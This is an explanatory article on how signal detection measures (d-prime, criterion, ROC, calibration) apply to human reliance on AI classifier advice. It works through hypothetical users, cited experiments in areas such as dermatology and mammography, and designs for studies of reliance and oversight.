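# Signal detection measures of human reliance on AI classifiers

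## Basic measures of discrimination, bias and calibration

Signal detection theory is a way of measuring how well a person or a device tells two kinds of case apart, separately from any general leaning toward one answer. It grew out of work on radar, and its mathematics was essentially complete by 1954, when the psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets brought it into the study of perception. Researchers have since used it to study medical diagnosis, memory and juries, and more recently people who make decisions with the help of an AI classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as benign and malignant.

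A classifier advises a person by giving a label, a score or both, and the person makes the final decision. Because classifiers make mistakes, an evaluator wants to know whether the person follows the advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The overall rate at which the person follows advice does not measure this, because it combines the two cases.

### Two users who accept the same amount of advice

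Suppose a classifier labels 100 cases, each belonging to one of two categories, and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Users A and B each see every label and accept or reject it. Because there are only two categories, a user who rejects a wrong label gives the right answer.

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| User A accepts | 72 | 8 |
| User A rejects | 8 | 12 |
| User B accepts | 64 | 16 |
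| User B rejects | 16 | 4 |

Both users accept 80 of 100 labels, which matches the AI's 80% accuracy. Psychologists call this probability matching. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports that people sometimes come close to it, but more often underestimate an aid's accuracy and use it less than matching would predict.

The AI alone is correct in 80 cases. User A corrects 12 of its mistakes and wrongly overrides 8 of its correct answers, ending up correct in 84 cases. User B corrects 4 mistakes and wrongly overrides 16 correct answers, ending up correct in 68, so B would have done better by accepting every AI answer.

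Each user's four counts form a two-by-two table, and signal detection theory has a name for each cell. Take "the advice is right" as the signal. Accepting right advice is then a hit and rejecting it a miss; accepting wrong advice is a false alarm and rejecting it a correct rejection. (An evaluator can also take the true category of the case, say malignancy, as the signal, which changes what the measures mean.) Two rates carry all the information about how the user responds:

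$$H = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms} + \text{correct rejections}}$$

The hit rate H is the proportion of right advice that the user accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the proportion of wrong advice that the user accepts. User A accepts right advice in 72 of 80 cases and wrong advice in 8 of 20, so H = 0.90 and F = 0.40. For user B, both rates are 0.80. User A therefore follows the AI more often when it is right, whereas user B follows it equally often whether it is right or wrong.

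### Discrimination and response bias

The two rates are hard to compare across people because both rise when a person becomes more willing to accept advice. Separating that willingness from the ability to tell right advice from wrong requires a model of how the person decides.

The usual model assumes that each piece of advice gives the person an impression of how likely it is to be correct. This impression may draw on the case itself, the AI's stated confidence or past experience with the tool. The model represents it as a single number, called the evidence. Correct advice tends to produce higher values than wrong advice, but the values vary from case to case, so the two distributions overlap and some wrong advice seems more convincing than some correct advice. The person accepts the advice when the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion. H is the share of the correct-advice distribution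 above the criterion, and F is the corresponding share for wrong advice.

In the equal-variance normal version of the model, both distributions are bell curves with the same standard deviation. The two measures that follow from it, in the form that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out for psychologists, are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

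Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25. Discrimination, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the means of the two distributions in standard deviations. A value of 0 means that the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. Response bias, c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the two means. When accepting the advice is the "yes" response, a negative c means a tendency to accept and a positive c a tendency to reject.

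For user A,

$$d' = 1.28 - (-0.25) = 1.53, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1.28 - 0.25) = -0.51$$

On a line where the wrong-advice distribution has its mean at 0, the right-advice distribution has its mean at 1.53, and the midpoint between them is 0.77. User A's criterion is at 0.25, about half a standard deviation below the midpoint, so A accepts a fair amount of advice that looks slightly more like wrong advice than right advice. For user B, z(H) and z(F) are both 0.84, so d′ is 0 and c is −0.84. B therefore has a stronger tendency to accept advice than A and does not discriminate between right and wrong advice at all.

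Separating sensitivity from criterion matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion, and remedies that assume their sensitivity has declined would fail. Similarly, an evaluator who finds that doctors accept too much wrong advice needs to know whether the doctors can't recognise wrong advice or accept nearly all advice.

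Real users can look very different from A and B. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same two measures to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks ranging from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When people's own answers differed from the AI's, they took the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Entering those two averages in the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. People therefore discriminated a little between right and wrong AI answers, and clearly leaned toward keeping their own. These figures cover only disagreements, so they are hard to compare directly with those for A and B, which include all 100 cases.

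These measures assume that the two normal distributions have equal variance. If the variances differ, d′ changes when the criterion changes, even if the person's ability stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot test this assumption. Testing it requires graded responses, such as confidence ratings.

### The likelihood ratio and the ROC curve

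Beta (β), an older measure of response bias, is the likelihood of evidence at the criterion level when the advice is right, divided by its likelihood when the advice is wrong. A value of 1 means no bias, and values below 1 mean a bias toward accepting. At user A's criterion, the right-advice curve has a height of 0.18 and the wrong-advice curve a height of 0.39, so β is 0.45. User A therefore accepts advice even when the evidence is only about half as likely to occur with right advice as with wrong advice.

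β cannot show bias when a user does not discriminate between right and wrong advice. In the equal-variance model, the natural logarithm of β equals c multiplied by d′, so when d′ is 0, β is 1 wherever the criterion lies. User B, who accepts 80% of advice whether it is right or wrong, therefore has a β of exactly 1, the value for no bias. The measure c does not have this problem because it does not depend on d′, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that many authors now recommend it over β. People's discrimination of AI advice is often poor, so c seems the safer choice for studies of reliance too.

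The criterion can move while discrimination stays fixed, so one d′ corresponds to many pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical. User A's curve passes through F = 0.40, H = 0.90. With a neutral criterion, A would move along the same curve to about F = 0.22, H = 0.78. A cautious user C, with A's discrimination and the opposite bias (c = +0.51), would be at F = 0.10, H = 0.60. User B is on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

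The area under the ROC curve summarizes discrimination across all criteria. It runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect discrimination. Under the equal-variance model, it equals the standard normal cumulative probability at d′/√2, which is 0.86 for user A and 0.5 for user B. If A were shown one piece of right advice and one piece of wrong advice side by side, A would pick out the right one 86% of the time.

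### Calibration

Accepting or rejecting is an all-or-nothing response, but people and classifiers can also give a confidence level. Calibration is agreement between that confidence and the observed frequency of being right. A forecaster is calibrated if 80% of the cases given 80% confidence turn out right, and likewise at every other confidence level used.

A forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong labels. Suppose someone estimates the probability that the AI is right for each of the 100 labels, and answers "80%" every time. The AI is right in 80 of the 100 cases, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But right and wrong labels receive the same estimate, so no criterion could separate them, and the area under the ROC curve is 0.5.

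A forecaster can also have perfect discrimination but poor calibration. Suppose another forecaster says "60%" for each of the 80 right labels and "40%" for each of the 20 wrong ones. Discrimination is perfect, because any cutoff between 40% and 60% separates the right labels from the wrong ones. Calibration is poor, because the labels given 60% are always right and those given 40% never are. Replacing 60% with 100% and 40% with 0% would fix the calibration. A similar replacement would not improve the discrimination of the forecaster who always states the base rate, because every label would still get the same number.

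Users A and B fit this pattern. The AI is right in 72 of the 80 labels that A accepts (90%) and in 8 of the 20 that A rejects (40%). If A reported 90% confidence in the AI when accepting and 40% when rejecting, A's confidence would be calibrated and would also discriminate between right and wrong labels. (These percentages equal A's hit and false-alarm rates only because A accepts as many labels as the AI gets right.) For user B, the AI is right in 64 of the 80 accepted labels and 16 of the 20 rejected ones, which is 80% in both groups. B would therefore be calibrated only by reporting the base rate of 80% in both cases. Researchers have several scores for the gap between confidence and frequency, but none of them can replace d′.

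Work on automation also uses "calibration" more loosely. Patton describes "calibrating" trust as bringing a person's trust into line with the system's reliability, on the idea that the person will then use the system at the best rate. User B uses an 80% reliable aid exactly 80% of the time and does worse than the aid, so matching the rate of use to the aid's reliability isn't enough.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

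Trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, a definition that most of this literature takes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the agent's advice. Lee and See hold that trust affects reliance, so people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't. Trust is therefore one possible cause of reliance. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to measure reliance by observing what people do.

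Appropriate reliance also depends on whether the advice is correct. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. They describe it as following the AI only when it is right, or as being able to tell right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. This is close to discrimination, which d′ measures, but a person who discriminates well can still set the criterion badly, as user C does.

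Raees and Papangelis, like many authors, call it over-reliance when a person accepts wrong advice and under-reliance when a person rejects right advice. User B does each 16 times in the same 100 cases under these definitions. The terms can also mean relying more or less than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would, and in that sense nobody can do both at once.

### Why agreement, accuracy and trust scores fall short

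Evaluators often report a simpler measure than d′ and c, the agreement rate, which is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. It appears in 8 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Users A and B both have an agreement rate of 80%. Because the rate pools cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, it doesn't measure how well a person distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice. It also counts as agreement cases where the person would have given the same answer without the advice.

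Final accuracy appears in 16 of the 22. It ranks A above B, but only because of where A's criterion lies. User C has the same d′ as A, 1.53, but accepts 48 of the 80 right labels and 2 of the 20 wrong ones, and so is correct in 48 + 18 = 66 cases. User B, who cannot tell right advice from wrong, is correct in 68. Somebody who accepted every label without reading it would be correct in 80. Hospitals and courts ultimately care about accuracy, so it is worth reporting, but it combines discrimination, bias and the quality of the AI in one number.

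*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025) reports a similar result with real doctors. In the study, 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, then saw AI advice and could revise their answers. When the dermatologist was initially wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched in 139 of 1,384 cases (10.0%). When the dermatologist was initially right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist switched in 82 of 569 cases (14.4%). The dermatologists therefore switched to wrong advice at a higher rate than to right advice, and the two rates imply a d′ of about −0.2. Accuracy still rose by about one percentage point, because there were far more cases in which switching would correct an answer than cases in which it would introduce an error.

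That negative value probably overstates the problem. The two rates come from different sets of cases, and in another test in the same study, participants relied slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice (a difference of 0.1 standard deviations). A fair reading of the two results together is that discrimination was near zero, which can't be seen from the gain in accuracy.

Accuracy can also stay the same while bias changes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. One group worked alone. Three groups saw recommendations drawn from GPT-4 output that were right 70% of the time, with or without extra material, and another could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. The signal was the presence of the theme, so a lower c means that people needed less evidence to say the theme was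 present. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But compared with the group that worked alone, c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that saw recommendations, while it did not differ significantly in the group that explored the evidence without one.

With a shift like that, more of people's mistakes are reports of themes that aren't there, which would be false accusations in the forensic setting that inspired the task. Each participant judged only 20 word sets, half of them for training, so individual estimates of d′ and c are rough, and a difference may exist even if it wasn't statistically significant. The result shows that equal accuracy is compatible with a changed criterion, but it is weaker evidence that the recommendations didn't affect accuracy.

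Trust questionnaires measure reliance even less directly. Patton gathered published correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used or followed an automated aid. The weighted average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variance in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a study of six people. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a later published version of the review, also reports that when experimenters made an aid more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence on it.

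A trust questionnaire written for a specific kind of AI advice can predict reliance somewhat better than a general one. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* studied 146 people who had first disagreed with an AI about how urgently to seek care. The new scale's trust items correlated at 0.35 with switching to the AI's answer, compared with 0.24 for an established survey of trust in automated systems and 0.07 for a scale of general readiness to trust. Low trust can even accompany heavy reliance. In the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said AI systems were prone to inventing facts and weak at mathematics, but still relied on them heavily.

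Even a questionnaire that predicted reliance perfectly would predict only how much advice a person accepts, so it could not distinguish users A and B, who accept the same amount. Küper and colleagues set out to test whether people with higher trust accept more right advice and also more wrong advice. A lower criterion raises both rates, even if the person gets no better at telling right advice from wrong.

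## Choosing what counts as the signal

In the scores for users A, B and C, the signal is correct advice. Many studies of AI-aided work instead use a fact about the case as the signal, such as the presence of a tumour in a scan or a weapon in a bag. The response is then the person's final decision after seeing the advice. A hit is a tumour that the person reports, and a false alarm is a healthy scan in which the person reports a tumour. Benk and Miller scored their word sets this way, with the presence of a theme as the signal.

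In the advice framing, the signal is that the advice is right and the response is to accept it, so d′ measures how well people tell right advice from wrong advice, and c measures their bias toward accepting or rejecting it. In the case framing, the signal is a fact about the case and the response is the final decision. Here d′ measures how well people's final decisions separate cases where the fact is true from cases where it isn't, and c measures their bias toward one decision or the other.

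### What each framing measures

Suppose a classifier labels scans "tumour" or "clear". It labels 80% of scans with a tumour and 20% of healthy scans "tumour", so its d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. A radiologist who copies every label makes the same decisions, and so also has a d′ of 1.68 in the case framing. In the advice framing, the same radiologist accepts all advice, right or wrong, and so doesn't discriminate between right and wrong advice.

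The case framing measures how good the final decisions are, regardless of how much the person or the AI contributed to them. The advice framing measures whether the person adds anything by choosing when to follow the AI. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool mostly needs the case framing, with the radiologist alone and the AI alone as comparisons. A hospital that relies on its radiologists to catch the tool's mistakes needs the advice framing.

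Some researchers reverse the advice framing, treating wrong advice as the signal and rejecting it as a hit. User A rejects 12 of 20 wrong labels (60%) and 8 of 80 right ones (10%), so d′ is still 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, but c changes from −0.51 to +0.51. A positive c means reluctance to reject advice when wrong advice is the signal, but reluctance to accept it when right advice is the signal, so readers have to check which framing each study uses before comparing biases.

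### Human oversight as error detection

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat errors, meaning inaccurate or unfair outputs, as the signal. They argue that human oversight of AI, which laws and ethical guidelines call for in high-risk settings, depends on the overseer reliably detecting these errors. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect both the overseer's sensitivity to errors and their bias toward or against reporting them.

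One such feature is the information that overseers receive. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI had extracted. Both the information they got beforehand and the design of what they saw during the task affected how well they detected errors.

Inaccuracy is the easier kind of error to score because the evaluator can compare each output with the truth, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the signal is a single wrong output or a failing system. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The AI was right for 90% of the sounds in the first block of ten, then 60%, 50% and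 finally 0%. Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them also answered each case before seeing the AI's advice, and their unaided accuracy did not decline.

Afterwards, 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes. If the signal is "the system is failing", these are hit rates without a false-alarm rate, because every participant saw the system fail. Without a control group that used a stable AI, we can't tell whether participants were insensitive to the decline or reluctant to report it, though the higher figure after a direct question suggests that at least some were reluctant. In the last block, the false-alarm rate is also missing for individual outputs. All the advice was wrong, so the 58% is the share of wrong advice that participants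 rejected, and there is no rejection rate for correct advice to compare it with.

Unfairness is harder to use as the signal, because there is no agreed truth to compare an output with. Langer and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to choose a standard of fairness before applying signal detection theory. That choice can greatly change the result. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 recommendations from a hiring tool and flags 24 as unfair. One evaluator counts a recommendation as unfair if it would change with the applicant's gender, while another does so if it is inaccurate.

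| Standard | Unfair outputs | Flagged among unfair | Flagged among fair | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would change with gender | 20 | 14 (70%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 1.67 |
| Inaccurate | 30 | 9 (30%) | 15 of 70 (21%) | 0.27 |

The overseer flagged the same 24 recommendations in both rows. Even with correct arithmetic, one evaluator would report good detection and the other almost none.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an algorithm unfair. The encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Fairness* describes comparative accounts, which hold that like cases should be treated alike but differ on which likenesses matter morally. On other accounts, an algorithm is unfair if it is inaccurate or if its processes are obscure. Some standards don't fit a case-by-case test. If obscurity makes an algorithm unfair, every output of an obscure system is unfair, and there are no fair outputs from which to calculate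 a false-alarm rate. A rule requiring equal error rates across groups applies to a set of decisions, so the overseer would have to judge sets rather than single decisions. Bambauer and Zarsky write that AI-governance frameworks and ethical guidelines offer little help in choosing between competing versions of unfairness, and that fixing one kind can worsen another. An evaluator therefore has to state the standard when reporting d′.

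### How the two framings are related

If the AI's advice shifts only a person's criterion, their discrimination in the advice framing equals their ability to judge the cases alone. The person's own evidence about a scan has a mean of d/2 for scans with a tumour and −d/2 for healthy scans, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, so their unaided d′ is d. They report a tumour when the evidence exceeds a criterion, which is k without advice. A "tumour" label lowers the criterion to k − s and a "clear" label raises it to k + s, so in both cases the person needs less evidence to agree with the AI.

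Now take only the scans that the AI labels "tumour". The advice is right if there is a tumour, and the person accepts it by reporting one. Assume that the person's evidence is independent of the AI's, given the true state of the scan. Tumours that the AI caught then look to the person like tumours in general, and healthy scans that it wrongly flagged look like healthy scans in general. With Φ for the standard normal cumulative probability (the inverse of z), the two acceptance rates are

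$$H = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d}{2} - k + s\right), \qquad F = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d}{2} - k + s\right)$$

and the usual formulas give

$$d'_{\text{advice}} = z(H) - z(F) = d, \qquad c_{\text{advice}} = k - s$$

For scans labelled "clear", the person accepts the advice by reporting no tumour. The same steps again give a d′ of d, and a c of −k − s. If the person has no bias when working alone (k = 0), c is −s for both labels, so the acceptance bias is the shift in the criterion. If k is not zero, averaging c over the two labels cancels it and leaves −s.

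Suppose that d is 1, k is 0 and s is 0.5. The person then reports a tumour at these rates:

| | AI labels it "tumour" | AI labels it "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour present | 84% | 50% |
| No tumour | 50% | 16% |

In the "tumour" column, the person accepts 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, so d′ is 1 and c is −0.5. The "clear" column gives the same result, because the person again accepts 84% of right advice (100 − 16) and 50% of wrong advice.

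The case framing combines the columns. With the classifier described earlier, the person reports 77% of tumours (0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 50%) and gives false alarms on 23% of healthy scans, for an aided d′ of 1.50. This is higher than the person's d′ without the AI (1) but lower than the AI's own (1.68). A radiologist who copies every label therefore makes better decisions than this person but catches none of the AI's errors.

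The derivation applies to one label at a time, and pooling the labels can distort the result when the person has a bias of their own. Suppose the person is reluctant to report tumours (k = 0.5), s is again 0.5, and tumours appear in 10% of scans. Most correct advice is "clear", which this person readily accepts, and most wrong advice is "tumour", which the person often rejects. The pooled acceptance rates are 91% and 35%, which give a d′ of 1.73, although the person's real ability is still 1. Much of the apparent skill at judging advice comes from a habit of answering "clear".

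Counting only disagreements distorts the result in the other direction. The averages from Berger and colleagues, which gave a low d′ and a positive c, cover only disagreements, where the person's evidence by definition already pointed away from the AI's answer. Someone with an unaided d′ of 1, no bias and a criterion shift of 0.35 toward the advice would switch to the AI's answer in 36% of disagreements where it was right and 19% where it was wrong, close to the observed 34% and 20%. So the low d′ doesn't show that people judge advice less well than they judge cases, and the positive c is compatible with a criterion that moves toward the advice. The averages cover ten very different datasets, and this is only one set of values that fits them.

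### When the evidence is not independent

The assumption of independence often fails, because scans that are hard for an AI tend to be hard for people too. Suppose that, among scans with the same true state, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence correlate at 0.5. The AI wrongly labels as "tumour" the fifth of healthy scans that look most like tumours to it, and the person's average evidence for a tumour is 0.70 standard deviations higher in these scans than in all healthy scans. The AI catches four-fifths of tumours, a much less selective group, so the person's average evidence is only 0.18 standard deviations higher in these than in all tumours. The gap between the person's average evidence for tumours and for healthy scans shrinks from 1 to 0.48 among scans labelled "tumour", and the person's d′ for telling right labels from wrong ones falls to about 0.5.

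The correlation also makes people appear biased toward accepting the AI's advice when they may not be. Both groups of flagged scans look more like tumours, so a person who never saw the AI's labels would still agree with them often enough to have a c of about −0.5. To attribute agreement to the advice, an evaluator therefore has to measure how often people agree with the AI without seeing its answer.

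Data analysed by Berger and colleagues contain good evidence of shared hard cases. The researchers compared ordinary advice-taking with a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks ties between the first person and the AI. These tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of cases when it was right, but against it in only 47% when it was wrong. Because the tie-breakers had not seen the AI's answer, the two figures are their accuracy on two sets of cases, and under independence they should be similar (apart from differences in the mix of true categories). The gap is more striking because the first person had been wrong in the cases where the AI was right, which should make those cases harder for people than average. The tie-breakers still did much better on them than on the cases where the AI was wrong, and the same tendency appeared in all ten datasets.

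Knowledge of where the AI fails raises the advice d′ above the person's unaided d′. A radiologist might know that a tool often mistakes surgical scars for tumours. A scar near a flagged area is then evidence about whether the flag is right, in addition to the radiologist's own impression of the scan. If that knowledge alone would separate right from wrong labels with a d′ of 0.75, the impression alone would give a d′ of 1, and the two are independent, the best combination has a d′ of √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25. Cases that are hard for both the person and the AI lower the advice d′ and can cancel this gain, so an advice d′ equal to the unaided d′ doesn't prove that the evidence is independent.

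### Splitting trials by whether the aid was right

Researchers often want to know what happens to people's perception when an aid is right and when it is wrong. If they calculate d′ in the case framing separately for the two sets of trials, a shift in the criterion will look like a change in perception.

For the person with a d′ of 1 and a shift of 0.5, tumours have the "tumour" label and healthy scans have the "clear" label when the AI is right, so the hit rate is 84%, the false-alarm rate is 16%, and d′ is 2. When the AI is wrong, the labels are reversed, both rates are 50%, and d′ is 0. The person's evidence is the same in both cases, but an evaluator might conclude that right advice doubles the person's ability to see tumours and wrong advice removes it. In general, the two values of d′ are d + 2s and d − 2s, and c is k in both cases, so the shift affects only the measure of sensitivity,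 not the measure of bias.

The person's criterion can depend on the AI's label but not on whether the AI is right, because the person doesn't know that on any trial. An evaluator who sorts the trials by the AI's label correctly finds a d′ of 1 in both groups, with criteria of −0.5 and +0.5. In a contingent criterion model, only the criterion changes with the AI's output.

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, sorted trials by whether the aid was correct. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas of a mammogram, here with a red box. Kunar recruited two groups of 20 people with no experience of reading mammograms and compared different ways of showing the boxes. In each condition, participants judged whether a cancer was present in 1,000 images, of which 100 contained one:

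| | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer present | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| No cancer | – | 225 | 675 |

In both experiments, d′ was highest with a correct box, lower with no box and lowest with an incorrect box. Kunar concluded that a correct box improved people's sensitivity to cancer.

The design doesn't allow that conclusion. There are three hit rates but only two false-alarm rates, because a healthy mammogram has no cancer for a box to mark correctly. The hit rate for correct boxes therefore has no false-alarm rate of its own. Pairing it with healthy images that have no box, where the software is also correct, inflates d′ as in the example above. Pairing it with healthy images that have a box means correct and incorrect boxes share one false-alarm rate, so any fall in misses raises d′ and lowers c. Kunar reported both changes for correct boxes, but with a shared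 false-alarm rate both would follow from the same fall in misses.

A box could still improve perception, because it shows people where to look. Participants missed fewer cancers when the box was on the cancer than when it was elsewhere, and the presence of a box alone cannot explain that difference. But they may have needed less evidence to report a cancer inside the box than outside it. Participants answered only "present" or "absent", so someone misled by a box in the wrong place scored a hit if the image also contained a cancer. Kunar recommends that future studies ask people to click on the cancer, which would remove this ambiguity.

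The overall error rates also fit poorly with the reported measures. When boxes appeared automatically, participants in the first experiment missed 26% of cancers and gave false alarms on 30% of healthy images. When they could choose whether to see the boxes, they missed 32% and gave false alarms on 17%. More misses and fewer false alarms mean a stricter criterion. Entering these averages in the formulas gives a c of about −0.06 with automatic boxes and +0.24 with optional ones. Kunar's analysis, which averages over the three kinds of trial, instead found a more lenient criterion with optional boxes.

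In the second experiment, participants who judged each image before seeing the box missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when boxes appeared automatically, and false alarms did not differ significantly. Fewer misses with the same false alarms should mean a higher d′, but the average d′ did not change, and Kunar calls the results "puzzling". Averaging may be part of the explanation. With correct boxes, misses rose from 6% to 11% when people judged the image first, which lowers d′ by 0.33. When the miss rate is 50%, it has to fall by 13 points, to 37%, to raise d′ by the same amount. A small rise in misses on the easy trials can therefore cancel a much larger fall on the hard ones.

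Kunar's error rates support a claim about reliance. People reported cancer in healthy images more often when the software had marked them with a box, and missed fewer cancers when the box was in the right place, so their answers followed the software. It is unclear whether the boxes changed what they could see.

In a later study from the same laboratory, *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) sorted trials by what the software displayed. They replaced the box with a text message beside the mammogram. Across four experiments, 152 people each judged 300 images, 30 of which showed a cancer. A message that a cancer was present or likely appeared with 20 of the cancers and 90 of the healthy images. The other images had no message or a message that a cancer was absent or unlikely.

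The message had a very large effect on the criterion, accounting for 54% of the variance that the other effects in the analysis left unexplained. Its effect on d′ accounted for 1.8% by the same measure and was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). A shift in the criterion alone would produce roughly this pattern. The criterion also shifted more when the message described a cancer as "present" rather than "likely", and more when every image had a message.

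However, sensitivity was not perfectly constant. The difference in d′ between images with and without a cancer message depended on the wording (p = 0.04) and on whether every image had a message (p < 0.001). Each person saw only ten cancers without a cancer message, so one extra miss lowered their hit rate for those images by ten percentage points. A constant d′ is therefore an approximation, but it describes these data much better than the large swings in sensitivity that appear when trials are split by whether the aid was right.

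## Designing an experiment that can show reliance

To tell whether advice changed a person's answer, an evaluator needs to know what the person would have answered without it. Nobody can judge the same case for the first time both with and without advice, so the evaluator needs a substitute for the missing answer. A concurrent design shows the advice together with the case and provides no substitute. A sequential design uses the person's own answer from before they see the advice. A control-group design uses answers from other people who never see advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design and 4 a concurrent one, with some using both.

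### Concurrent, sequential and control-group designs

In a concurrent design, the person sees the case and the advice together and answers once. The evaluator can calculate d′ and c from how often the person accepts right and wrong advice, as for users A and B. But the evaluator can't tell whether someone who agreed with the AI was following it.

Suppose a person and an AI are each right in 80% of cases, each case has two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) even if the person never sees the AI's output. If they agree in 75% of cases in a concurrent experiment, the advice accounts for only seven percentage points of that agreement, but researchers can't work this out from the experiment's data alone.

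Seeing the advice first may also change how people judge the case. People tend to adjust too little from a number or answer they are given, which psychologists call anchoring. Some may not judge the case at all. If the tool will show its advice immediately in real use, the evaluator wants to measure these effects too.

In a sequential design, the person answers, sees the advice and may then revise the answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes this design from research on how people use human advisers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that people answer first, because this makes them form their own view before they consult the AI and lets the evaluator calculate how well someone could do by combining that view with the AI's advice.

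The evaluator can now see every revision, but has to assume that the first answer is what the person would have said without advice, and that the advice caused the revision. Either assumption can be wrong. People who expect advice may put little effort into their first answer, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it. The second screen also gives them another look at the case, and some would change their minds without advice.

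In a control-group design, the evaluator randomly assigns people to work with or without the AI and compares the groups' hit rates, false-alarm rates, d′ and c, so no one has to give two answers. In many medical studies, the same people instead judge cases under both conditions. The comparison gives the average effect of the advice but doesn't identify whose answers it changed. If some people move toward the AI's answer and others move away, the changes partly cancel and the advice seems less influential than it was.

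Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, used such a control group in an online game. On each of three maps, players chose 25 of 1,024 cells to drill for oil. Some played alone, and others saw cells suggested by an AI of low, medium or high accuracy. Players tended to score better with the AI than without it. The researchers measured reliance by how close each player's choice was to the suggested cell, and found that reliance generally rose with the AI's accuracy. Distance has the same weakness as agreement, since a player may choose a cell near the suggested one for other reasons, but the control group's choices can show how often that happens.

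Researchers can also combine the designs. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an experiment in which 1,096 online workers each predicted risk for 50 defendants. One group received no advice. Workers in another group made a prediction, saw the algorithm's prediction, and could then update their own. Including both groups lets an evaluator check whether first answers in the sequential design match the answers of people who never see advice.

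### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for sequential experiments. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that the person keeps when the AI is wrong. Suppose someone judges 200 cases with two possible answers:

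| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Keeps first answer | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 40 | 0 |

RAIR is 14/40, or 35%, and RSR is 15/20, or 75%. Neither measure uses the 140 cases in the last two rows, where the person had already given the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these because when someone keeps an answer that the advice matches, no observation can show whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgment. The person's final answers match the AI's in 159 of 200 cases (80%), but the advice changed only 19 of those answers. The reliance level, which counts only disagreements, is 19/60, or 32%.

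With two possible answers, a person who gives up a right first answer must be adopting the AI's wrong one. RAIR is therefore the hit rate among disagreements, and 1 − RSR is the false-alarm rate. Because z(1 − x) equals −z(x), the usual formulas become

$$d'_{\text{dis}} = z(\text{RAIR}) + z(\text{RSR}), \qquad c_{\text{dis}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{RSR}) - z(\text{RAIR})]$$

where "dis" means that they cover disagreements only. For the person in the table, d′ is 0.29 and c is +0.53.

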